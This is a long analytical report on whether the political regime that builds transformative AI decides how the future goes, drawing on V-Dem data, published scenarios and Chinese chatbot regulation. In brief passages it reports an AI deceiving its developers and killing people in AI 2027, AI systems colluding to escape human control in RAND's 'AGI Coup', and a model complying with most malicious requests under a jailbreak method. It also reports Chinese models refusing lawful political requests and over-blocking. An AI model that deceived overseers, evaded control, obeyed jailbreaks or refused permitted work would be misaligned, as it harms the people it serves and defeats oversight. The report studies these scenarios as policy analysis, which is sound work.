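# Democratic versus authoritarian governance of transformative AI

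## What the question is, and the terms it needs

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many people who write about its long-run effects think the future depends largely on the political regime under which companies or governments build it. They expect the future to go well if that regime is democratic and badly if it is authoritarian. Anyone who accepts this claim has a reason to prioritize a national lead in AI over goals such as slowing the technology down or agreeing on rules with a rival.

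Two American AI companies have prominently made the claim. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a newspaper essay covered by Fortune (2024) that the world must choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian powers, and that "there is no third option". He has kept to this framing since, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*. Anthropic made the claim more carefully in *2028* (2026), writing that a good transition "depends in part on where the most capable systems are built first". It reasoned that the builders' political system shapes the rules for AI, which help determine whose interests the technology serves.

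The words "in part" allow for other causes, which Altman's binary does not. Both companies compete with Chinese developers. Anthropic also asks for tighter limits on the chips those developers can buy, a policy that fits both its commercial interest and its stated conviction. ChinAI's newsletter essay *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* called the company's position dogmatic and accused it of ignoring contrary evidence.

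Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The term describes what a system can do, unlike "transformative", which describes its effect. Definitions of AGI differ in how much ability they require. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) sets a higher standard, requiring a system to do at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on many kinds of mental work.

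A government can have a capable AI system and still fail to act effectively on its output. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial of a fraud-detection system in a tax department. The system identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

### How researchers measure a regime

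Regime type describes how a state chooses, limits and removes its rulers. A liberal democracy has competitive elections, broad suffrage, civil liberties and courts that can bind the government. An autocracy, or authoritarian state, is a regime whose rulers cannot lose power through free elections.

The most detailed measurements come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asks country experts, typically five or more per indicator, to score matters such as press censorship and election violence. From these scores it builds an index of electoral democracy, E, which covers free elections, suffrage and the freedoms of speech and association that elections need. A second index, L, covers the limits that legislatures, courts and civil liberties place on the executive. Both run from 0 to 1, and V-Dem combines them into its Liberal Democracy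 Index:

LDI = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The last term multiplies the two parts, so a country gets a high score only if it does well on both. For 2025 the United States has E = 0.74 and L = 0.75, which gives about 0.57. China has E = 0.07 and L = 0.14, which gives 0.04.

A companion measure sorts countries into four classes. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give these figures for the end of 2025 (this Altman is the political scientist David Altman):

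| Class | What defines it | Countries | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and equality before the law | 31 | 7% | Germany, Japan |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with adequate freedom of speech and association | 56 | 19% | United States, Brazil |
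| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that fall short of free and fair | 57 | 46% | India, Russia |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia |

That makes 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, which hold 74% of the world's people. Some countries are close to a boundary, so Nord and colleagues say the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95.

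The United States ranks 51st of 179 countries and China 171st. The American score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, the largest drop in V-Dem's data for the country, which go back to 1789. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 score. Nord and colleagues moved the country out of the liberal class for the first time in over 50 years, though they mark it as a case that might still belong there.

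These numbers rest on expert judgement, and some parts update slowly because V-Dem scores election-specific indicators only in election years. The American figure for 2025 therefore still reflects the 2024 election. Other organisations use different criteria. Pew Research Center notes that Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties, while the Economist Intelligence Unit also counts political participation and political culture. Even so, no plausible correction would close the gap between the United States and China. The figures do cast doubt on treating a country's regime as fixed. The American score fell in one year by about a third of that gap, and building transformative AI may take several years.

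At the end of 2026, American companies lead in AI, which puts an electoral democracy ahead of its nearest rival, China, a closed autocracy. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and names Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, as the best Chinese model, which may be as much as nine months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds a smaller gap by measuring how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match earlier scores of closed ones. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The American lead was smaller earlier in the year. In March the top American model was only 2.7% ahead, according to the Stanford figures in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford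 report shows*, and in September a China specialist quoted in Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) called the gap "narrow and fragile". The United States also has far more computing power than China.

### Three questions that often run together

The governance of transformative AI involves three separate questions: which regime builds the AI, whom the people who control it answer to, and which regime exists afterwards. People who talk about "democratic AI" tend to treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

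An AI system built in a democracy can serve authoritarian practices. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six government uses of AI: Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, SlimmeCheck in the Netherlands, Lavender in Israel, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China and Sfera in Russia. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ significantly between democracies and autocracies, but found such features in both, in varying combinations. For example, security agencies took over administrative data for their own purposes, and staff ignored the human checks meant to restrain a system.

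Sania and colleagues' cases show that elected governments can run AI in authoritarian ways. They do not show how often that happens, because Sania and colleagues picked systems that already counted as surveillance, predictive policing or information control. They also do not show whether the harm is as great as in China or Russia, because the systems' scale and impact were not compared.

The regime in place after AGI is built may also differ from the one that built it. Bullock and colleagues start from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which liberty lasts only while the power of the state and the power of society stay in balance. AGI could upset that balance in two ways, even in a democracy that built it first. It could give the state so much capacity for surveillance and control that society can no longer restrain it (a "despotic Leviathan"),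 or it could spread so much power to private actors that the state loses its authority (an "absent Leviathan").

Winning the race does not determine the international outcome either, and a democracy that came second could remain a democracy. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at an acceptable cost, and that this could sometimes be unworkable.

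### State or private, accountable or not

This report calls people who make decisions about AI accountable if voters, courts, legislatures or the press can find out what they decided and can change it, stop it or remove them. Some government officials and some company executives are accountable in this sense, and others are not. It is therefore a mistake to equate state control of AI with autocracy and private control with democracy, as people often do.

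| | Deciders accountable to the public | Deciders not accountable to the public |
|---|---|---|
| **The state decides** | American limits on exports of advanced AI chips | AI surveillance by the security agencies in Xinjiang, China |
| **Private firms decide** | A company's AI software for reading medical scans, which needs a regulator's clearance | The leading AI companies' choice to pursue AGI |

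The export limits are a strong form of state direction of AI, since officials decide who may buy the most important input. Anthropic describes them as bipartisan policy across three presidential administrations, and voters changed the party in the White House twice in that time. The state also directs AI in Xinjiang, where its security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. The people they watch cannot remove those responsible in a free election.

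The private examples differ in much the same way. A firm that wants to sell scan-reading software in the United States chooses its own product, but it generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, which answers to Congress and the courts. No comparable body had to approve the aim of building AGI. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, ask whether democracies should allow this aim at all, and warn that the public may miss its chance to shape the work. The companies must obey the law, so they are not wholly unaccountable, but regulators are at a disadvantage. As Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power*, the leading labs understand the technology better than the officials who oversee them, and American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025.

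The formal owners of an AI company do not always control it. Private firms build many of China's best models, yet Segal sees little doubt that the Communist Party is in command, setting long-term strategy and directing the firms' efforts towards its goals. In the United States, it is still unsettled who is in command. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon is formally the more accountable of the two, because it answers to an elected president and to Congress. How much this accountability matters in practice depends on whether Congress uses its powers, and Nord and colleagues found that legislative constraints on the American executive fell by a third in 2025, to their lowest level in over 100 years. A decision can therefore move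 from the left column of the table to the right even though the same office still makes it.

### What would make regime type a leading determinant

Suppose two worlds differ only in the regime under which people build transformative AI. Regime type matters if one world's future goes much better than the other's. It is a leading determinant of the future if that difference is at least comparable to the difference made by changing alignment (whether an AI system reliably pursues the aims it is meant to have), the speed of progress, or the number of developers.

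These factors interact, so any ranking of them depends on what one assumes about each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future in which people lose control of AI scores 0 under any regime, and one in which they keep control scores 80 if a democracy built the AI and 30 if an autocracy did. If the chance of keeping control is 90%, replacing the autocracy with a democracy raises the expected score by 45 points. If the chance is 20%, the same change raises it by 10. Raising the chance of control from 20% to 90% adds 56 points under the democracy and 21 under the autocracy. Two people could therefore agree on how bad autocracy is and still rank regime type very differently, because one expects alignment to be easy and the other expects it to fail.

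It is also hard to find real evidence in which only the regime changes. Anthropic cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common method for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. But DeepSeek and its American rivals also differ in money, computing power and business model, and any of these might explain part of the gap, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the regime.

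Regime type may also affect outcomes through the other factors. If autocracies gave their engineers less freedom to report faults, their AI might be worse aligned, and a fair test would count that harm as an effect of the regime. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race pushes firms to release models without prudent safety measures and makes governments reluctant to regulate. That harm would not necessarily be an effect of regime type, because two democracies racing each other could face the same pressure.

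## How long-range scenarios use the political regime

A scenario exercise describes possible futures in enough detail to show how one event leads to the next. Think tanks, AI companies and independent forecasters have published several for advanced AI, and most include at least one future that goes well and one that goes badly. In most of these exercises, regime type does not separate the good endings from the bad, as one might expect it to if it were a leading determinant of outcomes. Anthropic makes the contest between democracies and an autocracy its main variable. Others treat the regime as background or as something that AI changes, and their endings depend on whether the AI is aligned, how many actors control it, how fast it improves and whether rivals make a deal.

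### A democratic lead as the main variable

The former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) made an early version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, so the race to AGI put the free world's survival at stake. He also asked whether the free world could avoid destroying itself on the way.

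In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects transformative AI to exist. In one, the United States and its allies have a commanding lead. In the other, companies under the Chinese Communist Party are about even with American ones.

The reasoning starts with compute. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better algorithms, and this advantage compounds once AI systems do much of the research themselves.

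Those figures describe chip production and a future under stricter rules, not what Chinese laboratories can use today. Anthropic argues that the laboratories make up much of their shortfall by smuggling chips, renting American chips in South-East Asian data centres, and training models on answers harvested from better ones, known as distillation. It wants policymakers to close all three routes, and thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

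In the commanding-lead scenario, policymakers have closed the loopholes. China doesn't get the abilities that American models have in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to write the rules. Other countries adopt American AI, the coalition grows, and the United States gains leverage to bring China into agreements on AI and trade. In the neck-and-neck scenario, the loopholes stay open. Chinese models are slightly worse, but the state and the economy adopt them faster. Chinese cyber forces get into more of the world's critical systems, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI services in poorer countries.

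The two endings differ less in who leads than Anthropic's introduction suggests. Anthropic warns there of China "even overtaking America", but in the neck-and-neck scenario Chinese models are still a few months behind. A democracy therefore has the best models in both endings, with a smaller lead in the neck-and-neck one. That ending is also close to present conditions. Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more in May 2026, and Raschka estimated in December that the best open Chinese model was about three months behind.

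Anthropic's scenarios omit two other possible endings. In one, the United States has a commanding lead and the future still goes badly, because the AI is misaligned or the American government misuses it. In the other, China catches up and little harm follows. Without these endings, readers cannot separate the effect of the lead from the effects of everything else Anthropic changed along with it. Anthropic names "resilience", a country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic transition, as one of four fronts of the competition. It then sets that front aside, although it is the one where a democracy might stop being democratic.

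Anthropic's commercial interest is relevant to this choice of endings. Besides chip controls, the company asks for penalties for distillation, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, and for government help exporting American AI, which would enlarge its market. Its good ending resembles the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI and then sets terms for others.

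### Regime type in the background

For RAND, an American research organisation, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, described eight futures, which they tested and revised through 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They sorted the futures by how many actors develop AGI and by who gains power from it:

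| | AGI strengthens the United States | AGI strengthens its adversaries | AGI weakens both | Development stops or slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several developers** | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: allies coordinate their rules and deny rivals chips | *Cold War 2*: China reaches rough parity with the United States | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap and spreads to companies, radicals and criminals | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers skirt |
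| **One leading developer** | *The New '90s*: Washington controls AGI and rivals are over a year behind | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits autocracies and China gains most | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems collude and escape human control | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China risks war rather than fall behind for good |

Neither of the two dimensions Pavel and colleagues use is regime type. They list the relative benefit of AGI for authoritarian and liberal regimes among several "related variables", which they discuss only where they seem important. The columns record national power, so a United States that grew stronger while its elections deteriorated would still belong in the first column. In *The New '90s*, the American government directly controls AI development. Pavel and colleagues assume that it finds ways to govern the technology properly, but they do not explain how voters or courts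 would ensure that it does.

The coalition scenario has democracy in its title, but it depends mostly on other conditions: the United States keeps its lead in research and talent, AGI earns enough to attract investment, allies coordinate their chip controls, and developers make the systems reliable. A group of allied autocracies that met the same conditions might gain a similar advantage.

*Authoritarian Advantage*, by Pavel and colleagues, is the exception because it assumes that AGI fundamentally favours autocracies. In this scenario, automated surveillance lets rulers identify dissidents precisely, and an AI adviser tells them truths that frightened subordinates would hide. Democracies adopt AGI more slowly because of privacy laws and public consultation, and are weakened by unemployment and disinformation. The argument about the adviser requires an AI that is both loyal and truthful.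 Pavel and colleagues presume this, but China's rulers could not trust the adviser if China could not align its systems.

In their conclusion, Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor. They also list competition between the United States and China, relations between governments and firms, the capacity for international governance, alignment, and economic disruption, but not regime type.

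The European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) left the political regime out at an earlier stage. CFG's *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control development. In one scenario, "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits. In one ending, AI stocks plunge, funding collapses and some start-ups fold, but cheap, useful tools remain and spread. In the other, a late breakthrough reaches an openly available model, somebody removes its safeguards, and automated hacking spreads. Neither ending depends on whether a democracy or an autocracy built the AI.

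CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine that it judged important for policy and reasonably independent of one another. The nine include automated AI research, alignment that still works when AI exceeds human ability, a clear front-runner, and a narrow American lead over China. Neither list includes regime type, although the 25 include the result of the 2024 American presidential election. CFG then treated each of the nine as true or false, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.

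CFG ruled out scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead, unless there is an international agreement. A clear front-runner is a developer at least a year ahead of all others, and a narrow American lead means that the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Both conditions also hold if a Chinese developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, because the American "lead" is then negative. Taken literally, the rule therefore excludes a case that matters here, a Chinese lead of at least a year without an international agreement.

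CNAS wrote a framework for thinking about American and Chinese power, without a good or a bad ending. It describes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects.

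CNAS then follows the choices the two governments would face in four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. These phases could blur if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders cannot tell that it exists. The phases would read the same if the two countries' names were swapped, so regime type plays little part in them. It matters more in the recommendations, where CNAS urges Washington to limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and to offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy. CNAS also recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society at home and abroad.

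### When the regime is a result

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland published with three colleagues in April 2025, has two endings that start from the same political situation. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a Chinese rival by a few months. AI does most of the company's research, and staff find evidence that their best system has been deceiving them. A small group of company leaders and officials must decide whether to continue.

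AI 2027 has two endings, which diverge when the leading American project decides how to respond to signs that its AI is misaligned. If the project keeps racing, the American government spreads the AI through its armed forces and bureaucracy, partly because it fears China. The AI helps to build a robot economy and, when it no longer needs people, kills them with a biological weapon. If the project slows down, the government merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers, who switch to a design whose reasoning people can read and eventually build an aligned superintelligence. Both endings start with the United States in the lead and under the same regime, so the difference between them depends on what the leading project does about misalignment.

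In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, power shifts to an oversight committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president, and the superintelligence is aligned to this committee. Kokotajlo and Lifland have the committee use its power in a way that is largely good for the world. Yet Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the same team's later work, wrote that *AI 2027* ended "in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power". The disagreement is partly about what makes an ending good, because Americans in this future are alive and rich, but much depends on a committee they mostly did not elect.

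China's regime changes too. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* notes that the scenario includes a democratic revolution and Chinese AI systems that betray the Communist Party. Democracy in China is therefore a result of superintelligence rather than the reason it was safe. China's leaders do adopt a hasty alignment method that fails, but Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute this mainly to China being behind in the race and unable to slow down without falling further back.

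*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, has a good ending that depends on Chinese cooperation. The American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the two countries make a verifiable deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, then spend a decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Because an autocracy is a partner in this scenario, avoiding disaster does not require a democratic victory. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

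### The rival axes

The exercises share three other dimensions, and each of them affects how much the regime matters.

| Exercise | What separates its futures | Role of regime type | Aligned or misaligned | One dominant power or several | Fast or slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2028 scenarios | Size of the democracies' lead | Main variable | Not varied | Two rivals, close or far apart | Fast in both |
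| Pavel and colleagues, eight futures | Number of developers, and who gains power | Background, except in *Authoritarian Advantage* | Fails in *The AGI Coup* | Main axis | Not a separate axis |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, *AI 2027* | Whether the leading project stops to fix alignment | Background, then a result | Main variable | Very few actors in both | Fast in both |
| CFG, five scenarios | Speed and centralisation | Absent from the listed factors | One of nine factors | Main axis | Main axis |
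| CNAS, framework | Which state has AGI | Background, possibly a result | One of five mechanisms | Changes with the phase | Current pace or faster |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | A single recommended path | Background | Solved during the delay | Power spread widely | Deliberately slowed |

Regime type matters little if people lose control of the AI, so *The AGI Coup* and the race ending of *AI 2027* could happen under any government. Some types of AI might be easier to control. Foresight Institute published a scenario in which people develop powerful but controllable tools with limited agency and get many of the benefits expected from AGI.

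How much the political regime matters depends on how many powers remain. Writers on AI use "singleton" for a single decision-maker with no effective rival anywhere in the world, which could be a democratic world government, a dictator or an AI system. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that without strong international coordination, superpowers will probably race for AI that gives an overwhelming advantage. If such AI is feasible, a single superpower could come to dominate the world beyond challenge. Everyone would then live under the power of that state's regime, so the kind of regime would matter enormously. In a plural world, where several powers can check one another, Chinese success in this race would still be grave for people living under the Chinese Communist Party, but democracies elsewhere could survive it.

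The number of developers is a poor predictor of whether the resulting world will have one dominant power or several. In *The AGI Coup*, several companies race to build AGI, and their systems then cooperate and behave as one power. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* also begins with several developers, four of them racing in early 2027. A world with several powers can also contain singletons on a smaller scale. For example, two superpowers might balance each other abroad while neither can be challenged at home.

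A given lead matters more when AI progress is faster. At one point in *AI 2027*, the Chinese project is two months behind while AI is making American research 25 times faster. Those two months equal about 50 months of progress at the old pace, or roughly four years, and a lead of that size might decide a war. In CFG's "Plateau", by contrast, a rival matches the late breakthrough within four months. By then officials no longer expect AI to give a decisive military edge, so it matters much less who builds the best model first.

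The political regime of whoever builds transformative AI therefore matters most to someone who expects AI to be controllable, progress to be fast and one power to become dominant. Anthropic assumes fast progress, and neither of its two endings includes a loss of control, but it rejects the idea that there is a point after which one side has conclusively won.

### What a scenario can establish

A scenario can show that a causal path is possible, or at least that its author can find no obvious flaw in it. It also exposes the assumptions the path requires. Pavel and colleagues list these assumptions after each future so that readers can judge them and watch for signs that they are failing. This makes scenarios useful for planning. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a Canadian workshop, concludes that governments should prepare for the full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence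 within five years.

The exercises are much weaker evidence of how likely any future is. Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for impact rather than probability. CFG said it left out any scenario in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Counting the published futures that end in tyranny or extinction would therefore measure which outcomes their authors thought worth warning about.

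Kokotajlo and Lifland come closer to forecasting. They call *AI 2027* roughly their mode, meaning the single course of events they found most likely, and say their median date for AGI was somewhat later. But the most likely of many detailed stories can still be improbable, because each added detail can only lower a story's probability, even though it makes the story easier to imagine. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰).

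The absence of regime type from most of the axes is also only weak evidence that it is unimportant. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed mainly AI experts, whose technical focus may have shaped the scenarios. CFG's published storylines run only to about 2029, and CFG may have thought China's form of government too unlikely to change by then to be worth varying. Anthropic, Pavel and colleagues, and Kokotajlo and Lifland also did not write two versions of the same future that differed only in regime.

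These exercises draw on forecasts of when AI will advance and who will lead, but none gives a probability of AI-enabled autocracy, meaning an autocracy that AI creates or greatly strengthens. Pavel and colleagues cite a survey published in January 2024, in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could automate all human tasks by 2047. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reported a consensus among the experts consulted that China was "highly unlikely" to produce a major new advance in AI, but gave no percentage. Three years later, China still trails, though by a margin of months.

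A forecast of which regime will control the most powerful AI would need at least three estimates: the chance *a* that an autocracy builds it first, the chance *t* that this autocracy then becomes democratic, and the chance *d* that a democracy which builds it first becomes autocratic. The chance that the first builder ends up as an autocracy is

a × (1 − t) + (1 − a) × d

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autocracy has a 15% chance of winning the race (*a*), a winning autocracy has a 10% chance of later ceasing to be one (*t*), and a winning democracy has a 15% chance of becoming an autocracy (*d*). The total chance of autocracy is then about 26%, of which 13.5 points come from an autocracy winning and 12.75 from a winning democracy turning autocratic. Anthropic's two scenarios address only *a*. Reducing *a* to zero would still leave a 15% chance of autocracy, because the winning democracy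 might not remain democratic.

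## How a state can direct AI development

A government directs AI when it steers what developers build, which models they may release and who may use them. Democracies and autocracies both do this, but an autocracy might do it faster, because no independent court or legislature can delay it, and it might do it mainly to protect its own rule. China is the best place to test both ideas because its government uses most of the known methods at once and its AI industry is second only to the American one.

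### Plans, money and ownership

The Chinese government sets broad targets and leaves most of the work to companies. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), the government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to create more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. State investment funds, including an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, support these targets. The government is also building a National Integrated Computing Network to pool computing power from public and private data centres, and local governments from Shanghai to Shenzhen have set up AI laboratories.

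RAND expects state support to speed up Chinese AI, but credits private firms with most of the industry's growth. It also found waste, including in how chips are allocated among companies. It thinks even massive subsidies will not easily make up for the compute that export controls deny to Chinese developers.

Foreign readers can overrate such plans. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that Americans who worry about China often mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. A target for 2030 shows what officials want. Learning whether the state changes what firms produce requires comparing firms that received its help with firms that did not.

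*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compares Chinese facial recognition firms with police contracts, some of which gave access to far more surveillance video than others. Firms whose contracts gave them more video went on to write substantially more software for commercial customers. Any police contract brings money and reputation, so the difference suggests that the data itself helped. The state can therefore strengthen private developers without telling them what to invent. The finding may not apply to chatbots, though, because developers train them largely on text from the internet, which the police do not control.

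The Communist Party also has people inside the companies. Its constitution calls for a Party organisation in any firm with at least three Party members. In 2021 a state-owned company linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the chatbot Doubao, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The stake earns little, but the seat lets officials learn the firm's plans early and influence them. Regulators can also decide who may own a developer. They ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the Chinese start-up Manus, and some of Manus's former investors bought it back in August 2026, according to Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026).

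### How a chatbot gets approved

The Chinese state's most direct power over a chatbot is to keep it from the public. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) traces this power to the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Measures require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before launching a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services completed the process.

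The rule covers nearly every public chatbot and image generator. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* distinguishes this filing from an older algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. The large-model filing is much harder because officials test the model themselves over several rounds.

Companies prepare for those tests using a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a developer who ignores it is unlikely to get through the filing process.

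A company that wants to launch a chatbot first samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and rejects any source where more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection it samples again, then filters everything that remains. For each type of data, such as text or images, assessors check at least 4,000 items by hand and at least 10% of the total by software. At least 96% of the items must pass the manual check, and at least 98% must pass the automated one.

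The company then tests the model's answers against a list of 31 risks. It needs at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum number for each risk, and a library of at least 10,000 keywords to spot forbidden content.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 200 | 50 |
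| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | None | 20 |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance | None | 20 |

At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that avoids all mention of politics.

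According to *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to the 2024 draft standard, a company sends the authorities its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for the workers who label training data. Officials then get access to the model before release and run their own tests, which may differ from the company's.

The published thresholds are only a minimum, and much of the pressure on companies is informal. The Chinese technology company NetEase, which sells compliance services, says that provincial offices of the CAC often demand higher scores than the standard requires. It advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000. Developers must also update the questions monthly, which Bit Wise attributes to changing censorship directives. A company that cannot be sure what officials will ask has a reason to block more than the written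 rules require.

The consequences of failing a review depend on the stage. If reviewers find illegal content in a batch of labelled training data, the company must discard the batch. If the model itself fails, the company must retrain it or strengthen its filters before it is tested again, and cannot open the service to the public in the meantime. After launch, the CAC can fine a company or shut it down. From April to July 2025, it ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. Pan and Xu quote its report that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other firms had become better at blocking political and pornographic material. Companies must also suspend service to users who repeatedly enter forbidden content.

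China Briefing reports that intermediaries charge roughly $2,000 to $11,000 to handle a filing, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. The limits on data are a heavier burden, and in 2024 Alibaba publicly asked regulators to loosen them and focus on what models produce. Companies could also cheat, because they run the standard's tests themselves. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies could train on forbidden data and hide it.

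### What the content rules do to the models

Researchers outside China can measure the results by asking Chinese models political questions. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five foreign ones 145 such questions, in most cases in 100 separate conversations each. The questions covered protests, dissidents and other subjects that Chinese censors are known to suppress, along with 30 less sensitive topics. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the foreign models refused more than 3% of the time.

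DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A user who knew nothing about Liu would not realise that anything was missing.

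These differences might come from Chinese training data, which decades of censorship have already limited, rather than from anything developers did to satisfy the CAC. But if the data were the whole explanation, Chinese models should be far more open in English. They were only somewhat more open, and still refused much more than foreign models. The gap was smaller on less sensitive topics, which is evidence against Chinese models simply being weaker or more cautious overall. ChatGLM, the most open of the four, was the only one released before the Measures took effect, but it came out of a university, which might equally explain its openness. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

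Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a tighter design on newer models. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only whether the place was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about the foreign democracy and 29% of those about the fictional country. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the city was Chinese, it declined and recommended official channels.

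The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organise people, but 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about criticism. The models still refused many requests that only criticised the government, even though three of the four could correctly label such requests as non-mobilising 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may block too much because the penalty for blocking too little is worse.

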